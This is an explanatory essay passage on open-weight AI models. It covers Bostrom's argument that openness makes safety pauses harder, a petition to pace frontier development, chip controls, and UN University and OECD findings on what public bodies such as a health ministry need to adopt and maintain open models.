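In 2017 the philosopher Nick Bostrom raised a different objection, that openness could make it harder for developers to slow down. A developer far ahead of its rivals can stop to work on safety and still keep its lead. If everyone shares their code and scientific findings, that lead shrinks, and any precaution that causes a delay may let a rival overtake it. Bostrom thought the short-term effects of openness were mostly good, and he favoured openness about safety methods and developers' goals. He worried about sharing what makes systems more capable as they approach a very advanced level.

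A developer whose nearest rival is a year behind can pause for nine months and stay ahead. But AISI measured open-weight models at four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, so a nine-month pause could let a freely downloadable model overtake the developer's.

One reply is that keeping weights secret wouldn't end the race, since closed developers already compete intensely. Another is that a pause needn't depend on one company's lead. On 28 July, four days after the letter on open weights, employees of leading AI companies published Pacing the Frontier, a petition asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

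Openness could make such an agreement harder to enforce, because a few companies can agree to wait, but nobody can make everyone with a copy of the weights wait. How much this matters depends on what limits progress. Training a more powerful model takes a great many chips, which few organisations have, so a government could still slow progress at the frontier by controlling those chips. It would have much less influence over cheap improvements to models people have already downloaded.

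### What turns released files into a working ecosystem

More than half of the foundation models on the market in 2025 had open weights, according to the OECD's *AI openness*. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that advises on economic policy, expects such models to help start-ups enter the market, students learn by experimenting, and governments adapt AI to local needs without sending sensitive data abroad. It also warns that managing openness poorly could reduce trust. Countries that lack the computers or people to use these models won't get these benefits from open weights alone.

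Stinckwich and colleagues studied that gap for the United Nations University and the Asian Development Bank. They asked what would make an AI system a digital public good, an open technology that meets a standard covering privacy, harm and contribution to the UN's development goals. They reviewed policies, interviewed experts and surveyed 37 people from different sectors. Very few AI systems meet the standard, and the university's rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, writes in a foreword that none has yet been formally recognised.

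The survey addresses trust more directly than the download studies do. In the answers, openness and public benefit appeared as separate ideas, and privacy and safeguards linked openness to legitimacy and trust. Stinckwich and colleagues conclude that public bodies will need responsible data handling before they adopt a system, however open it is. The result is only suggestive because the survey had 37 respondents, and it concerns what people consider important, not whether they trusted a particular model.

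Suppose a health ministry downloads a free model to answer patients' questions in a local language. The ministry needs documentation of the training data and the model's known weaknesses, because its staff can't tell from the code how the model will behave. It also needs examples in the local language and staff who can test the answers before patients see them. People in countries less prepared for AI gave more weight to free access, local adaptation and training than others did. The study recommends public investment in local data and in the ability to test models.

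The ministry's work continues after launch. Its own fine-tuning may introduce new mistakes, and patients may use the system in ways nobody expected. Stinckwich and colleagues therefore want continued testing, a procedure for handling incidents and a way for people to challenge harmful decisions. They also recommend writing down who is responsible for what. Otherwise, the original developer, the company that adapted the model and the ministry could each assume that another would fix a fault.

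All of this takes money long after the model is downloaded. The study proposes shared public computing power, and funding that depends on regular reports of results as well as a project's initial approval. A donor that pays for a launch but not for the following years may leave the ministry with a model it can legally modify but can't afford to maintain.
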